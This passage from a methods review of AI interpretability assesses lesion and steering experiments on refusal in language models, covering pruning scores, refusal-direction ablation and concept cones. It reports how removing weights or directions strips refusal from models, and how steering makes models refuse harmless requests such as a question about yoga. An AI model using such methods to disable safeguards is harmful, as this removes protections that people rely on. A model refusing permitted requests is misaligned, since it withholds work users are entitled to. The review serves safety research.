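The first test is to apply each lesion at several doses and plot the score on one task against the score on the other. If both lesions reduce a single resource, all the points will lie on one path that never slopes downward, however different the two tasks' performance curves are. In the two-module example, the points form separate paths from (100, 100), toward (10, 90) for one module and toward (90, 10) for the other. A single dose of each lesion can reveal a crossover, but it can't show whether the tasks still dissociate at lower or higher doses.

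*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ablating 8, 16, 32 or 64 attention heads that seemed to share a role in reasoning with ablating random heads that had no assigned role. In Qwen3, the targeted ablations consistently did much more harm. In Llama 3.1, the effect had already reached its maximum at eight heads, so the experiment could not cleanly separate the roles. Mistral degraded sharply whether the heads were targeted or random, which suggests that it was sensitive to losing heads in general.

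Random lesions of the same size show how much of an effect comes from the amount removed. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing chosen types of layer lowered average benchmark accuracy about as much as removing the same number of random layers. Without this control, the drop might have been mistaken for evidence of what those layers do. The control requires several random lesions, because some of the random draws included critical early layers and did far more damage than others.

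A lesion that does more damage than a random control is not necessarily selective either. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared targeted lesions in a small Gemma model with three random lesions of equal size. Targeting one set of MLP weights reduced the model's replies to punctuation, while the random lesions left much longer replies. The targeted weights clearly mattered more, but a model that produces only punctuation has lost almost every ability.

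Lesions that remove the same number of weights may not do the same amount of damage. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) reports that removing half the weights of Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 30% with one selection method and more than a hundredfold with another. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed the top 1% of weights that were important across languages, which raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. When they targeted weights important to only one language, the model kept working overall. A fair comparison should therefore also include random lesions large enough to cause the same overall damage as the targeted one.

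For activations, the equivalent control is to add a random direction of the same length as the one under study. When *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) added a direction meant to switch a Qwen model from English to Chinese, 99.4% of the characters in the model's output were Chinese. With a random direction of the same length, 2.7% were. This is strong evidence that the effect came from the direction rather than from the size of the change to the activations.

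The two tasks also need to be equally vulnerable to damage, which is harder to arrange than equal scores in the intact model. Both tasks in the first worked example started at 100, and scores near the ceiling don't show how steeply performance will fall. It is better to damage many copies of the model at random and choose tasks, or subsets of questions, whose scores fall at similar rates.

General damage to a model affects some abilities before others. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* found that 16 tasks failed in a common order when models underwent untargeted noise, pruning or reduced numerical precision. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed whole layers from four small models. On average, function calling (producing correctly formed requests to software tools) and math suffered most, while safety and instruction following suffered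 least, though the order was only moderately consistent across models. A lesion that destroys a model's math but spares its refusals may therefore be only general damage. A lesion that destroys refusals but spares math would be more informative because it goes against the usual order.

Scores also need correcting for guessing. If random guessing would score κ and the model scores a, both as fractions, the corrected score is (a − κ)/(1 − κ). A model that gets 60% on a test where guessing yields 50% has a corrected score of 20%. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, the models appeared to retain 57 to 87% of their safety and knowledge scores after pruning. After correction, the range for safety was 29 to 64%, and one model's knowledge score was no better than chance.

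Finally, the experimenter should test both damaged copies on both tasks more than once and compare the results with those from the random lesions. Bates and colleagues explain why this comparison should account for the correlation between the two scores. If random damage nearly always lowers refusal and benchmark accuracy together, a copy with a moderate gap between the two scores may be more unusual than one where both are very low.

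The comparison should also include every lesion the experimenter tried. In *Stochastic double dissociations in distributed models of semantic memory*, Thomas and de Wet (1999) gave each of their networks 1,000 random lesions and tested its knowledge of living and non-living things. On average, double dissociations appeared only in networks with partly separate channels for different kinds of information, and only when living and non-living things relied on those channels to different degrees. But by picking out rare lesions, they could also find double dissociations in the fully distributed networks.

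## Removing weights and neurons

A language model has billions of weights, so researchers cannot delete them one at a time and retest the model each time. Instead, they estimate how much each weight matters to a behavior, remove the highest-ranked ones together, and see what changes. The ranking determines which sets of weights they remove, so it also affects how much they can conclude when a removal changes only that behavior.

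### The pruning score

The calculation starts with a prompt and a response of the kind under study, such as a harmful request and a refusal. The loss measures how unlikely the model is to give that response:

L = −log p(response | prompt).

The gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight w changes. Setting w to zero changes the weight by −w, so the loss changes by roughly −w × ∂L/∂w. The pruning score drops the minus sign:

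I(w) = w × ∂L/∂w.

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this score for every weight at once.

The sign of the score shows whether deleting a weight would make the response more or less likely. Suppose a weight w is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2. The score is −0.1, so deleting the weight would raise the loss by about 0.1. This would make the response less likely, so the weight helps produce it. If a second weight is also 0.5 but its gradient is +0.2, its score is +0.1, and deleting it would make the response more likely. A ranking by absolute value treats the two weights as equally important, though removing them has opposite effects.

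The score is only an estimate. It assumes that the loss changes linearly as a weight is reduced to zero, and it is computed for each weight separately, although the experiment removes thousands together. The evidence therefore comes from the ablation that follows.

A weight may also rank highly for refusal because the model needs it to write sentences at all. Researchers therefore compute a second ranking on ordinary instructions with harmless answers. If S_target(q) is the top fraction q of weights for the behavior under study, and S_harmless(p) is the top fraction p for harmless tasks, they remove only the set difference:

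S_target(q) − S_harmless(p).

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. They ranked weights by absolute score on 420 harmful instructions paired with a model's own refusals, then excluded the weights that also mattered for harmless instructions. Zeroing the weights that were left, about 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six standard language tests fell only mildly.

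This is a single dissociation, so refusal might just be easier to damage than the abilities those six tests measure. The region is also large, since 3% of a 7B model is about 200 million weights. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked the usual refusal phrases, but a reply can lack them without being harmful.

### Removing the ability to give harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues instead studied a model's ability to produce a harmful answer once refusal is removed. They worked mainly with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. For each model, they collected harmful answers from a copy that could no longer refuse, and used 412 of them to rank the weights.

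They kept the sign of the score for harmful answers, so that they removed only weights that helped produce those answers. For harmless tasks they used the absolute value, to protect any weight with a strong influence in either direction. They chose p and q on separate validation requests, looking for values that kept harmfulness low and maintained high accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The lesions removed at most about 0.001% of the weights, or 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

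The pruned models gave less harmful answers under all eight types of jailbreak, but the size of the reduction varied. When the attack combined translated requests with a role-playing instruction, harmfulness fell by more than 99% in all three models. When the prompt contained 256 invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, it fell by 93% and 95% in the Qwen models but by only 44% in Llama. With 16 examples, the pruned Llama scored 0.245 and the original 0.218, so pruning did not help. Llama may have another way to produce harmful answers when the prompt contains enough examples to follow.

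### Generation and refusal

Orgad and colleagues claim a double dissociation between generating harmful answers and refusing harmful requests, the most explicit such claim about a safety behavior. Their appendices give figures for both lesions in two of the models. Because the models usually refuse when asked directly, the researchers sometimes measured generation by prefilling, which means writing the first words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. They always measured refusal without prefilling.

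| Model | Weights removed | Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | Prefilled? | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.55 | Yes | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Generation | 0.04 | Yes | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 0.73 | No | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 0.17 | Yes | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Generation | 0.00 | Yes | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Refusal | 0.78 | No | 4% |

The results meet the crossover criterion, DD2, by a wide margin. For each model, the copy without generation weights refuses far more than the other copy, and the copy without refusal weights gives far more harmful answers.

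Here, though, a crossover does not rule out a single mechanism. Davies's proof assumes that more of a resource never worsens performance on either task. Generation and refusal violate this assumption because a refusal scores well on the refusal task and badly on the generation task. If a single mechanism set the model's tendency to comply, lowering that tendency in one copy and raising it in the other would produce the same table.

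The way the researchers made the lesions adds to this worry. They first tried to remove refusal with their usual method, by deleting the weights that most supported refusals, but this did not work properly. They then deleted weights from the opposite end of the ranking for harmful answers, the ones that held harmful answers back. Orgad and colleagues report that the sets of weights for different capabilities barely overlap, but these two sets could hardly have overlapped, because they came from opposite ends of one ranking.

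Orgad and colleagues also disrupted refusal with the older method of Wei and colleagues, which scores weights on the refusals themselves. The refusal rate fell to 11% in Llama and 19% in Qwen. Harmfulness reached 0.78 and 0.64, which shows that removing these weights can yield usable harmful answers, not just replies without an apology. But the older method removed about 2,600 times as many weights, and in Llama the two methods' sets of refusal weights overlapped by only 0.02%. Removing either set is enough to disrupt refusal, so neither can be called the location of refusal.

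Making both lesions in one model gives stronger evidence against a single dial. If one dial controlled both refusal and harmfulness, a model that gave fewer harmful answers would refuse more. Instead, models with both lesions often produced incoherent text, which neither refuses nor helps. On the validation requests, adding the generation lesion to models that could not refuse, and prefilling their answers, cut harmfulness by 82% in Llama, 95% in the smaller Qwen and 91% in the larger one. The researchers limited these lesions to those that lowered TriviaQA accuracy by at most five percentage points.

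However, they measured that accuracy before adding the refusal lesion. The two lesions together might do general damage that neither does alone. Testing models with both lesions on harmless questions would show whether they do. The effect was also less complete on new requests. In a later experiment with both lesions and prefilling, Llama scored 0.35, compared with about 0.67 without the generation lesion, and the larger Qwen still scored 0.46.

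That experiment tested whether pruning weights within a short run of layers could produce each effect. For refusal, pruning within five to seven consecutive layers, or 11 to 16% of the model's depth, worked as well as pruning throughout the network. For harmful generation, the run had to cover half of the layers in Llama, and even half was not enough in the Qwen models. The weights for harmful generation are therefore identifiable and very few, but spread widely across layers.

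### Explaining and detecting harm

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether models could judge, yes or no, if a request was harmful and explain why. After the generation lesion, the models often refused to answer these questions. Llama refused all requests for an explanation, up from 50%, and Qwen2.5-14B refused 99%, up from 1%. The researchers used prefilling to find out whether the models could still do both tasks.

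The researchers describe the models' abilities to explain and detect harm as largely intact. That is fair for Llama's explanations, whose average rating from a judge model fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5, but Qwen's fell from 5.0 to 3.9. Llama can still detect harm, but less reliably than before. It still labeled every harmful request as harmful, but it also labeled 32% of harmless ones that way, up from 2%. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of request therefore fell from about 0.99 to 0.84. Rescaled so that guessing scores 0 instead of 0.5, its accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.68.

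The refusal lesion also damaged these abilities. Llama's explanation score dropped to 3.0, partly because the model tended to carry out the request instead of analyzing it. Qwen recognized only 63% of harmful requests. With the older, larger lesion, Qwen gave fluent but absurd explanations, in one case objecting to a request about pirated software because "pirate software" was ambiguous. Perhaps refusal and harmful generation can be separated from each other, but neither can be fully separated from understanding harm.

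In Llama, lesions aimed at detection reduced detection, trivia accuracy and coherence together, so the researchers found no selective lesion. In Qwen, a lesion reduced the rate of "yes" answers on harmful requests from 99% to zero, while the model still refused 81% of such requests. But the lesioned model answered "no" to almost everything, so the lesion may have damaged its ability to say "yes" rather than its ability to detect harm. Its average accuracy on six language tests, some of which consist of yes-or-no questions, also fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

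### Is the selectivity built in?

The set difference keeps weights that matter for harmless tasks from being removed, and the researchers chose the lesion size partly by its effect on trivia accuracy, so some of the selectivity comes from the method. It is unclear whether the same method would make any behavior look separate.

Orgad and colleagues tried the method on factual knowledge. They scored weights on the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions and removed them at a range of lesion sizes. In all three models, harmful generation declined roughly in step with factual accuracy, so the method does not guarantee a clean separation. This is a useful control, but factual recall is a difficult target because many tasks depend on it, including answering a harmful request. A narrower harmless behavior, such as writing recipes, would be a closer match to harmful generation. The researchers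 say that other capabilities may be separable too.

The researchers applied the same selection rule to the pretrained version of Llama, which provides another check. Pruning that lowered trivia accuracy by at most five points reduced the harmfulness of prefilled answers by 47.5% in the pretrained model and 92.2% in the instruction-tuned one. The selection rule can't explain this difference.

They also removed random weights, matched to the targeted ones in number and size within each weight matrix. This had almost no effect on harmfulness or on ordinary tasks, so the number of weights removed does not explain the result. But because the random removal did little damage, it does not test whether removing other weights would have been just as selective if it had caused as much overall damage as the targeted removal.

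The next-ranked weights are a more demanding comparison because they do affect behavior. The researchers kept the original set and removed a similar number of weights ranked just below it. Harmfulness fell, but by less than when the original set was removed. The difference was large in the Qwen models and modest in Llama, where removing the next-ranked weights also harmed instruction following more. The ranking therefore identifies weights that matter more than those just below them, but at least in Llama, the boundary of the set looks like a chosen cutoff rather than the edge of a distinct component.

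Another problem is that pruning made Llama refuse 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The Qwen models rarely refused them but often apologized before answering. Orgad and colleagues reply that pruning also reduces harmfulness when the models cannot refuse, so increased refusal does not fully explain the reduction. This supports a separate effect on generation, but it does not show that the pruned weights are dedicated to harmful content, because pruning also changed how the models treated harmless requests.

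When the researchers fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 examples, the models gave harmful answers again, but these were often less useful than they appeared. Some copied the format of a harmful answer without including anything usable, and a judge model rating their practical value gave more low scores than it gave the unpruned models after the same training. The removed weights were therefore necessary for the way the original model produced such answers, but retraining could build a substitute. This fits the researchers' claim that the weights are necessary but not sufficient.

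### One mechanism for many kinds of harm

Orgad and colleagues scored weights on one category of harm at a time and tested the pruned models on another. They removed requests that belonged to both categories, such as one for malware that steals personal data. In almost every pairing, pruning substantially reduced harmful answers in the category it had not targeted. If harmful generation had a separate mechanism for each subject, pruning based on malware, for example, should have little effect on hate speech.

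The result is evidence for a shared component but doesn't show what that component does. It could represent harmful content in general, or something that harmful answers have in common, such as continuing to help after recognizing that a request is forbidden. The second possibility is plausible because the effect spilled over into financial advice, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests.

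Harmful generation and ordinary abilities became more separate across the checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. For each stage of training, the table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than five points. The researchers prefilled all the answers, and in the last column they had also removed refusal.

| Training stage | Reduction, refusal left in place | Reduction, refusal removed |
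|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1% | Not tested |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70.4% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimization | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning seems to work mainly by strengthening refusal. The refusal rate rose from 46% to 96%, and much of the effect disappeared once the model could not refuse. After preference optimization, which trains the model to favor better answers over worse ones, pruning reduced harmful generation even when the model could not refuse.

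These stages came in a fixed order, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of safety training from that of further training of any kind. Mistral-7B-Instruct provides some evidence because it had instruction tuning without explicit safety training. With refusal removed, the reduction in that model was only 12.2%, so instruction tuning alone does not seem to be enough. Model size also matters. In the Qwen2.5 family, the researchers found no separation at 1.5 billion weights, separation with significant drawbacks at 7 billion, and the cleanest separation at 14 and 32 billion.

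### Lesions made before fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For instance, a model trained to give risky financial advice may suggest illegal street racing to someone who is bored.

Orgad and colleagues investigated this with data on bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky finance. For each subject, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and used its answers to 1,000 other prompts to score the weights. They then removed the selected weights from the original, un-fine-tuned model and fine-tuned it on the same 5,000 examples.

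The pruned models learned the narrow behavior about as well as the unpruned ones, but the behavior spread less to other subjects. In most cases, removing weights selected using one subject also limited the spread after training on another. Removing matched random weights did not limit the spread, and removing the weights for harmful generation did so only occasionally. Pruning had some drawbacks, including a marked drop in coding ability when the researchers pruned Qwen2.5-14B using the extreme sports data.

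These weights were removed before fine-tuning, so the experiment concerns how the behavior develops. It suggests that fine-tuning normally uses these weights to generalize, but it does not test whether an already misaligned model still depends on them.

### When removing neurons changes only the wording

Other researchers remove whole neurons. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) studied the 350,208 MLP neurons of Qwen3-4B. They measured refusal as the gap between the model's scores for opening words such as "Sorry" and those such as "Sure". They ranked the neurons by how strongly each one's output affected this gap, multiplied by how much its activation changed when they scrambled letters in the harmful words of a prompt.

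Removing the top 50 neurons, all in the last fifth of the network, reduced the gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the gap by 0.2%. Copying the top 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into six harmless ones made the model refuse all six. By these measures, the neurons look necessary and sufficient for refusal.

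In the full replies to 520 harmful requests, the lesion changed the type of response in 80% of cases, but only three replies complied, and all three included disclaimers. Most often, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. These warnings persisted even after the researchers removed 500 neurons. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control how the model refuses, not whether it does.

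In the first test, removing neurons almost never produced compliance, but in another test in the same paper, removing 50 neurons changed 12 of 14 replies from refusal to compliance. The second test used the original 16 prompts, two of which the model had not refused even before the removal, and stopped each reply after 60 tokens. The short replies probably explain much of the discrepancy, since a reply that does not open with a refusal may still turn into a warning.

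*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* offers a similar warning.

The 2026 paper reports that removing 0.1% of MLP activations cut refusals by more than half in most of the eight models tested. The refusal rate fell from 90% to 34% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B. Harmful help increased much less. A judge model's scores for how fully the replies complied rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models.

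The 50-neuron result also varies between models. Lesions of the same size reduced the gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Even within Qwen3-4B, the neurons did not play the same role in all refusals. After the lesion, 7 of 17 replies to prompts about suicide changed from unclear answers to refusals.

Liu and colleagues then compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after its instruction and safety training. All the weight changes above their threshold were in the attention blocks, and none involved the 50 neurons they had identified. They infer that training redirected signals through existing neurons. If so, the part of the network needed for a behavior is different from the part that training changed. Zong and colleagues, however, restored more refusals by copying MLP weights than by copying attention weights, so Liu and colleagues' result may not hold for other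 models, or may depend on the threshold they used to exclude small changes.

### Neurons for conversation and for tool use

Models refuse less often when they can act through software tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and with an instruction to use tools. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with tools, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%.

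The researchers asked whether different neurons handle requests with tools and requests in conversation. In four late layers, they measured how much each neuron contributed to a direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. Using half of the requests, they selected one set of neurons that contributed more with tools and another that contributed more in conversation. On the other half, they replaced each set's activations with their averages on harmless requests and measured the harm signal in the final layer in both settings.

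This design directly tests for a crossover, which seven of the eight models showed. With sets of 800 neurons or more, removing the tool neurons weakened the harm signal with tools more than removing the conversation neurons did. In conversation, removing the conversation neurons weakened it more. With 8,000 neurons, the average difference was 0.31 to 1.58 standard deviations with tools and 0.73 to 2.48 in conversation. Removing either set also had a larger effect than removing random neurons matched by layer and overall contribution.

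However, the way the researchers selected neurons makes this pattern likely. They chose neurons that contributed unequally to the harm signal in the two settings, then measured a similar signal a few layers later. Tests on new requests show that the inequality is stable, but if the contributions simply add up, the expected result is close to a crossover. Still, gpt-oss-20b did not show a crossover, so the pattern was not inevitable. That model sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, which may make the neurons harder to compare. The same test on attention heads also gave inconsistent results, as removing the other setting's heads did more damage in 8 of 28 comparisons.

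The crossover also does not show that each set serves only one setting. It comes from comparing the effects of two lesions, and each lesion could weaken the signal in both settings, as in the earlier example of two modules that share two tasks.

The larger gap in the evidence is that Rodríguez and colleagues did not count refusals after removing these neurons. The harm signal is a poor substitute for that count because, in their own results, models refused much more often in conversation than with tools at the same signal level, especially when the signal was weak. The neurons may therefore affect the strength of the harm signal in each setting without explaining why a model refuses in one and complies in the other.

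## Removing and adding directions in the activations

Rodríguez and colleagues chose neurons by how much each contributed to a direction separating harmful from harmless requests. Other researchers intervene on such a direction itself rather than on weights or neurons. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) made this the standard way to study refusal.

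### The refusal direction and its two tests

To find the direction, the researchers run a model on harmful and harmless requests and record the residual stream at one layer and one token position. They average the vectors for each kind of request and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

This is the difference-in-means direction. Let r̂ be the same vector scaled to length 1. The test for necessity is projection, which removes whatever part of an activation x lies along r̂:

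x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂.

For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 10), the dot product is 11. Subtracting 11r̂ from x leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which is the part of x at right angles to r̂. If the model stops refusing harmful requests after this subtraction, the direction was necessary for refusal. Adding the direction on harmless requests, x′ = x + r, tests whether it is sufficient. If the model starts refusing them, the direction is enough to produce refusal, given that the rest of the network is working.

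Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and projecting out the direction sharply reduced these refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

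The effect is large and has held up well, but the tests provide only limited evidence about location. The researchers removed the direction at every layer and every token position, so the result can't show at which layer the removal was necessary. They added it at only one layer, but they chose that layer and the token position by testing many candidates and keeping the one that performed best on validation requests.

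The direction's meaning also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the difference between the average activations for the two groups mixes harmfulness with refusal. The yoga reply is consistent with this, since the model refused and gave danger as the reason. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead contrasts prompts that a model refused with prompts it did not. The resulting direction is closer to refusal, although the refused prompts will usually be more harmful too.

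### One direction or several

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained directions to pass both tests while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. Removing a trained direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, by about 40% less on average than removing the difference-in-means direction did. Some of the older method's side effects therefore came from how it estimates the direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

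They also found whole families of directions that control refusal. A concept cone consists of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the b's are perpendicular directions and no λ is negative. The aim is for every direction in the cone to pass both tests. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though in the larger cones more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in small models.

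A refusal cone with more than one dimension refutes the idea that only one direction controls refusal, but it doesn't show that there are several mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first two coordinates of an activation add up to more than 5, and a harmful request produces (3, 3). Removing either coordinate, or any direction between the two, lowers the sum to 3 or less, so the model stops refusing. Adding any of these directions raises the sum. The model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though its refusal depends only on the sum.

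Wollschläger and colleagues noted that perpendicular directions need not be independent. Removing one often made the activations in later layers point less strongly along the other, because those layers compute from what remains. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this criterion and affected refusal more than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together disrupted refusal more than removing the difference-in-means direction.

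This is better evidence for several mechanisms, but the toy model could produce the same result. Removing one of its coordinates leaves the other at 3, and in a stream with thousands of entries the cosine similarity would hardly change. So directions can be independent and still contribute to a single decision. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained every direction toward the same target replies, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction, and they note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

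Different reasons for refusing have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed one for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions for safety refusals clustered together, separate from those for tasks the model can't do or requests that are too vague. Yet adding any of the directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The geometry can also depend on how refusals are worded in the training data. According to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), training on more varied opening phrases can spread refusal over more dimensions.

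### Why a direction is not a place

Because the residual stream carries every layer's output forward, a refusal signal written at layer 10 may still be readable at layer 20. Removing the signal at layer 20 could stop the refusal even if layer 20 did not help compute the signal.

A refusal direction can transfer from one kind of network to another. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used a single rotation to map the direction from a transformer into Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model with no attention heads, where it still controlled refusal. To find the parts of a network that produce the refusal signal, researchers have to look for whatever writes to the direction. Son and colleagues measure how much each attention head adds along it, and silence MLP blocks one at a time to see how the signal changes.

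Reading a signal at a layer is even weaker evidence. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) fitted a harm direction at every layer of four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts had almost no projection onto this direction in roughly the first eight layers, after which the projection grew steadily. This growth shows where harm becomes detectable, which is useful for identifying harmful prompts. But the researchers removed nothing from the activations, so the result doesn't show where the model computes or uses harm.

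Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, directly compared reading a direction from the activations with removing it. Their models attach a speech front end to an existing text model, and they asked which of the two carries refusal of spoken requests. They fitted a direction separating harmful from benign speech at each site, then removed it at one site at a time. They measured refusal by how much higher the model scored openers such as "Sorry" than openers such as "Sure" for its first output token. In Qwen2.5-Omni, whose text model has 28 layers, this margin was 6.85 on harmful requests before any removal. The table shows how the margin changed for four categories of harm that they had not used to fit the directions.

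| Where the direction was removed | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Connector from audio to text model | −0.013 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Removing a random direction changed the margin by no more than 0.02 at any site, so the large effects did not come from disturbing the activations in general. At layer 8, the direction being studied separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly, but removing it there had almost no effect. A researcher who looked only for the earliest readable signal would therefore have chosen the wrong layer for this intervention.

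The small effect at layer 8 doesn't rule out a contribution from the early layers. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together changed the margin by −6.01. Later layers may restore the signal when only one layer loses it, but the combined effect could also come from layer 15, which has a large effect on its own. No tested direction at the connector mattered, but the model does use the audio, since silencing the whole audio encoder changed the margin by −4.7. A direction fitted on the text model alone had 99% of the effect of the audio direction at layer 16, so the combined model seems to have inherited much of its dependence on these directions from its text model.

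Part of the effect comes from a difference in wording between the harmful requests, which were natural commands, and the benign ones, which came from templates. When Foo and Lee refitted the layer 16 direction using naturally worded benign prompts, the change in the margin shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. Directions fitted to separate one set of benign prompts from another changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by as much as 1.89, slightly more than the refitted harm direction did. After the refit, layer 16 still mattered much more than layer 8 (−1.79 against −0.03). The evidence that the layers differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that the direction represents harmfulness. Foo and Lee claim only to have found where the margin depends on the direction, not where the model computes refusal.

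### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

The refusal direction may mix harmfulness with refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds a direction for each, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar figure, 0.16, for GPT-OSS, and *HARC* also finds the two directions nearly perpendicular at the layer where they differ most. Cosine similarities this close to zero show that the directions are distinct, but Wollschläger and colleagues' experiments show why they can't establish independence.

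The causal evidence comes from asking the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction mostly did not. The refusal direction seems to push the model toward negative words, regardless of whether it represents the request as harmful. In an example from the researchers' slides, a model correctly answers "Certainly" when asked the same question about a bomb-making request, but adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". If that direction had strengthened the model's representation of harm, the answer would have stayed "Certainly".

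Adding the refusal direction makes the model refuse a harmless request without making it judge the request harmful. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the judgment, but it also makes the model refuse. This pattern would be expected if recognizing harm were an earlier step that feeds into refusal. The result is evidence against treating the two as the same thing, but it is only a single dissociation, because recognition never changes while refusal stays the same.

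Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, claim to have found that other half. They derived a "recognition axis" for harmful meaning and an "execution axis" for refusal. After disabling the attention heads they identified as critical to refusal, they strengthened the recognition axis by a factor of up to 20. The model's output grew more explicit and toxic, but its refusal rate stayed at 0%. This shows that a stronger harm signal can't restore refusal without those heads, but not that recognition has no effect on refusal in an intact model.

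In a separate experiment on intact models, Wu and colleagues wrote 100 ambiguous prompts, such as requests that could mean either calming a noisy person or killing someone. They then added the recognition axis to the models' activations to push the models toward the harmful reading.

| Model | Prompts read as harmful | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% |
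| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% |

Mistral and Qwen refused nearly every time they adopted the harmful reading, so recognition and refusal were tightly linked in those models. Only Llama usually continued, mostly with a warning. Even Llama's behavior may be due more to the prompts than to separate mechanisms for recognition and refusal, because half the prompts asked for stories, and models don't necessarily learn to refuse dark stories.

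To test the opposite dissociation, Wu and colleagues added the execution axis to harmless prompts. On one set of prompts, Llama's refusals rose from 0 to 96%, but Mistral's reached only 42% and Qwen's 18%. When they subtracted the axis, the models gave more harmful answers. Neither measurement shows whether the models' judgment of harm stayed the same, so the second half of the double dissociation claim rests on an untested assumption. The first half rests on results from one model.

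Together, the studies make a good case that a model can refuse without recognizing harm. The evidence that it can recognize harm without refusing comes mainly from jailbreaks, damaged models and Llama-3.1-8B. The steering results are also compatible with a sequence in which refusal normally depends on recognition, much as the patient HM's memory loss fitted a hierarchy as well as it fitted two separate stores.

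### Two kinds of refusal in Gemma

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, looked for distinct kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. The model refuses harmful requests, and it also refuses or sidesteps questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" The researchers fitted one direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary questions and another that separates questions about the model from ordinary questions. At layer 20, the two directions were about 75 degrees apart.

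They describe the standard refusal direction as a mixture of such components. The geometry supports this only weakly. Their harm direction has a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the difference-in-means direction, but both estimate the same contrast between harmful requests and ordinary questions. With ten prompts of each kind and 3,584 coordinates, two fitting methods could easily produce directions that differ this much. The second direction has a similarity of only 0.24 with the difference-in-means direction.

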